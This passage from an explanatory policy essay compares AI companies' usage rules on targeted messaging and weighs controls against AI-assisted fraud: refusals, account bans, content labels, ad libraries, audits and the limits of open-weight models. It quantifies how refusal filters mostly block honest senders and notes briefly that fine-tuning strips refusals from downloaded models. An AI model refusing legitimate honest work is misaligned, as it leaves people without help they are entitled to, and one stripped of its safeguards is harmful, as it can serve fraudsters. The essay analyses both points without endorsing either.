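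| Anthropic | Bans targeting voters for campaigns; no general ban on tailoring | Bans it when it deceives people, including about whether they are talking to a human | Bans exploiting people because of age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| Google | No specific rule on tailoring | Bans impersonating a person in order to deceive, unless the user discloses it | No general rule, but bans fraud and scams |
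| Meta (Llama) | Bans discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and other essential services | Bans it without consent or legal right, and bans presenting output as human-written | No general rule for adults, but bans fraud |

None of the four forbids writing for a demographic group as such. They differ most on politics. OpenAI has moved from a ban on tailored campaign material to a ban on campaigning in general, so a candidate's texting bot would break its rule even if it disclosed that it was a bot. Anthropic once had a similarly broad ban but narrowed it in 2025 to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters. Anthropic's rules therefore allow a volunteer to use Claude for help with an honest campaign speech, but OpenAI's rules arguably forbid using ChatGPT for this.

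Anthropic's wording on vulnerable people closely follows the AI Act, and its 2024 policy specifically mentions payday loans intended to exploit people. Unlike the Act, the policy sets no threshold of significant harm, so as written it forbids more than the law does. Google and Meta rely more on their bans on fraud. Those bans don't cover expensive loans whose prices are stated honestly, which exploit people without deceiving them.

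Google and Meta also have separate rules for advertising. Since 2020, Google has let advertisers target election ads only by age, sex and location down to the postcode, where it still sells such ads. In 2023, Meta barred political advertisers and those advertising housing, jobs or credit from using its generative AI tools to write ads, though they could still upload ads written with another company's model.

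### Why refusals miss fraud and block honest senders

The simplest way to enforce a policy is to have the model refuse. Refusal works tolerably well when the text itself is harmful, such as a false polling date or a threat, but badly for targeted messages, because their harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have access to.

Catholic Charities could honestly send people on its waiting list a message in Spanish saying, "We can help with your asylum case, and the first call is free." The people who deceived Urbina could send the same message. A filter that checks only the text must allow both or refuse both, and asking users who they are won't help much because fraudsters lie.

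Even a filter that found some useful clues would mostly refuse honest people. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests for messages offering immigrants legal help, and fraudsters make 100 of them. The filter refuses 80 per cent of the fraudulent requests and only 5 per cent of the honest ones:

fraudulent requests refused = 0.80 × 100 = 80

honest requests refused = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

honest share of all refusals = 495 / (80 + 495) ≈ 86 per cent

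Twenty fraudulent messages would still get through, and each could go to thousands of people. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever honest users greatly outnumber dishonest ones. A charity that works with immigrants or pensioners would also get far more refusals than a shop selling shoes.

Refusals still stop careless people and slow the production of openly hateful or false material. But they were unreliable in 2025, when chatbots wrote phishing emails for Reuters, and a person who knows the language can write a short message without a model.

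### Accounts, labels, ad libraries and audits

*Account-level detection* examines what a customer does over time. One request for a post written as if by a proud Scot is unremarkable, but the Iranian operators' batches of Scottish and Latino posts were unusual. Of these methods, this is the best for catching organised deception because it uses evidence about the sender.

A ban rarely stops an operator for good, though. Storm-2035 returned at least twice, and an operator can move to another company's model. To detect misuse, a company also has to examine what its customers write, and those customers include clinics and lawyers with good reasons for confidentiality. The European Commission accepts some monitoring for misuse but says it shouldn't become general monitoring of what customers do.

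Account bans can also catch people who aren't deceiving anyone when the rule is too broad. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democrat running for president. His supporters had commissioned it, and it told users that it was an AI. The suspension was consistent with OpenAI's ban on campaigning chatbots, but the bot's openness made it much easier to find than a covert operation.

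The AI Act's *disclosure* rules require providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. According to Jarovsky, the marking rule has also applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and users of AI must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

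These marks show that a machine wrote a text, but it matters more who sent it. An immigrant who knows that a machine wrote an offer of legal help still can't tell whether it came from Catholic Charities. An honest clinic's letter and a fraudster's message could carry the same mark, and rewording a text may well remove it. A rule that makes senders identify themselves, as in political advertising, won't stop fraudsters from lying, but it is more useful because it gives authorities something simple to prove.

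*Ad libraries* let journalists and other outsiders compare versions of an ad, such as the lender's ad for men and its ad for women. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish every ad they show in the EU and keep it in the library for a year after it last ran. Each entry must include who paid for the ad, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its library was too slow and left out essential information.

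An ad library contains only ads, so it would not have included the WhatsApp messages to Urbina, the Reddit comments or any of the letters. It also can't show the ethnicity of an ad's audience. Meta and Google have stopped selling political ads in Europe, so their libraries contain little about new campaigns there, apart from political ads that run anyway.

*Audits* can find harms even if nobody intended them and no reader suspected them, which makes them the most promising way to detect discrimination. Researchers can ask a model for the same message to men and women, as Islam did, or run matching ads and compare their audiences. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. But an audit covers only the cases the auditor thought to test, on the version of the system in use at the time, and fraudsters don't volunteer to be audited.

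### What open-weight models escape

Most of these controls depend on a company running the model. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer sees no prompts and has no account to close. Users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Meta's policy for Llama still forbids fraud and impersonation, but Meta would usually learn of a breach only if somebody else discovered it.

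The AI Act normally exempts free and open-source systems, but the European Commission makes clear that the exemption doesn't cover forbidden practices. A lender that used a downloaded model to exploit people in debt would break the law just as it would with ChatGPT, although the violation would be difficult to detect.

Controls on delivery and payment don't depend on the model. The people who robbed Urbina could have used any model, or none, but they would still have needed a Facebook post, a WhatsApp number and an account to receive the Zelle payments.
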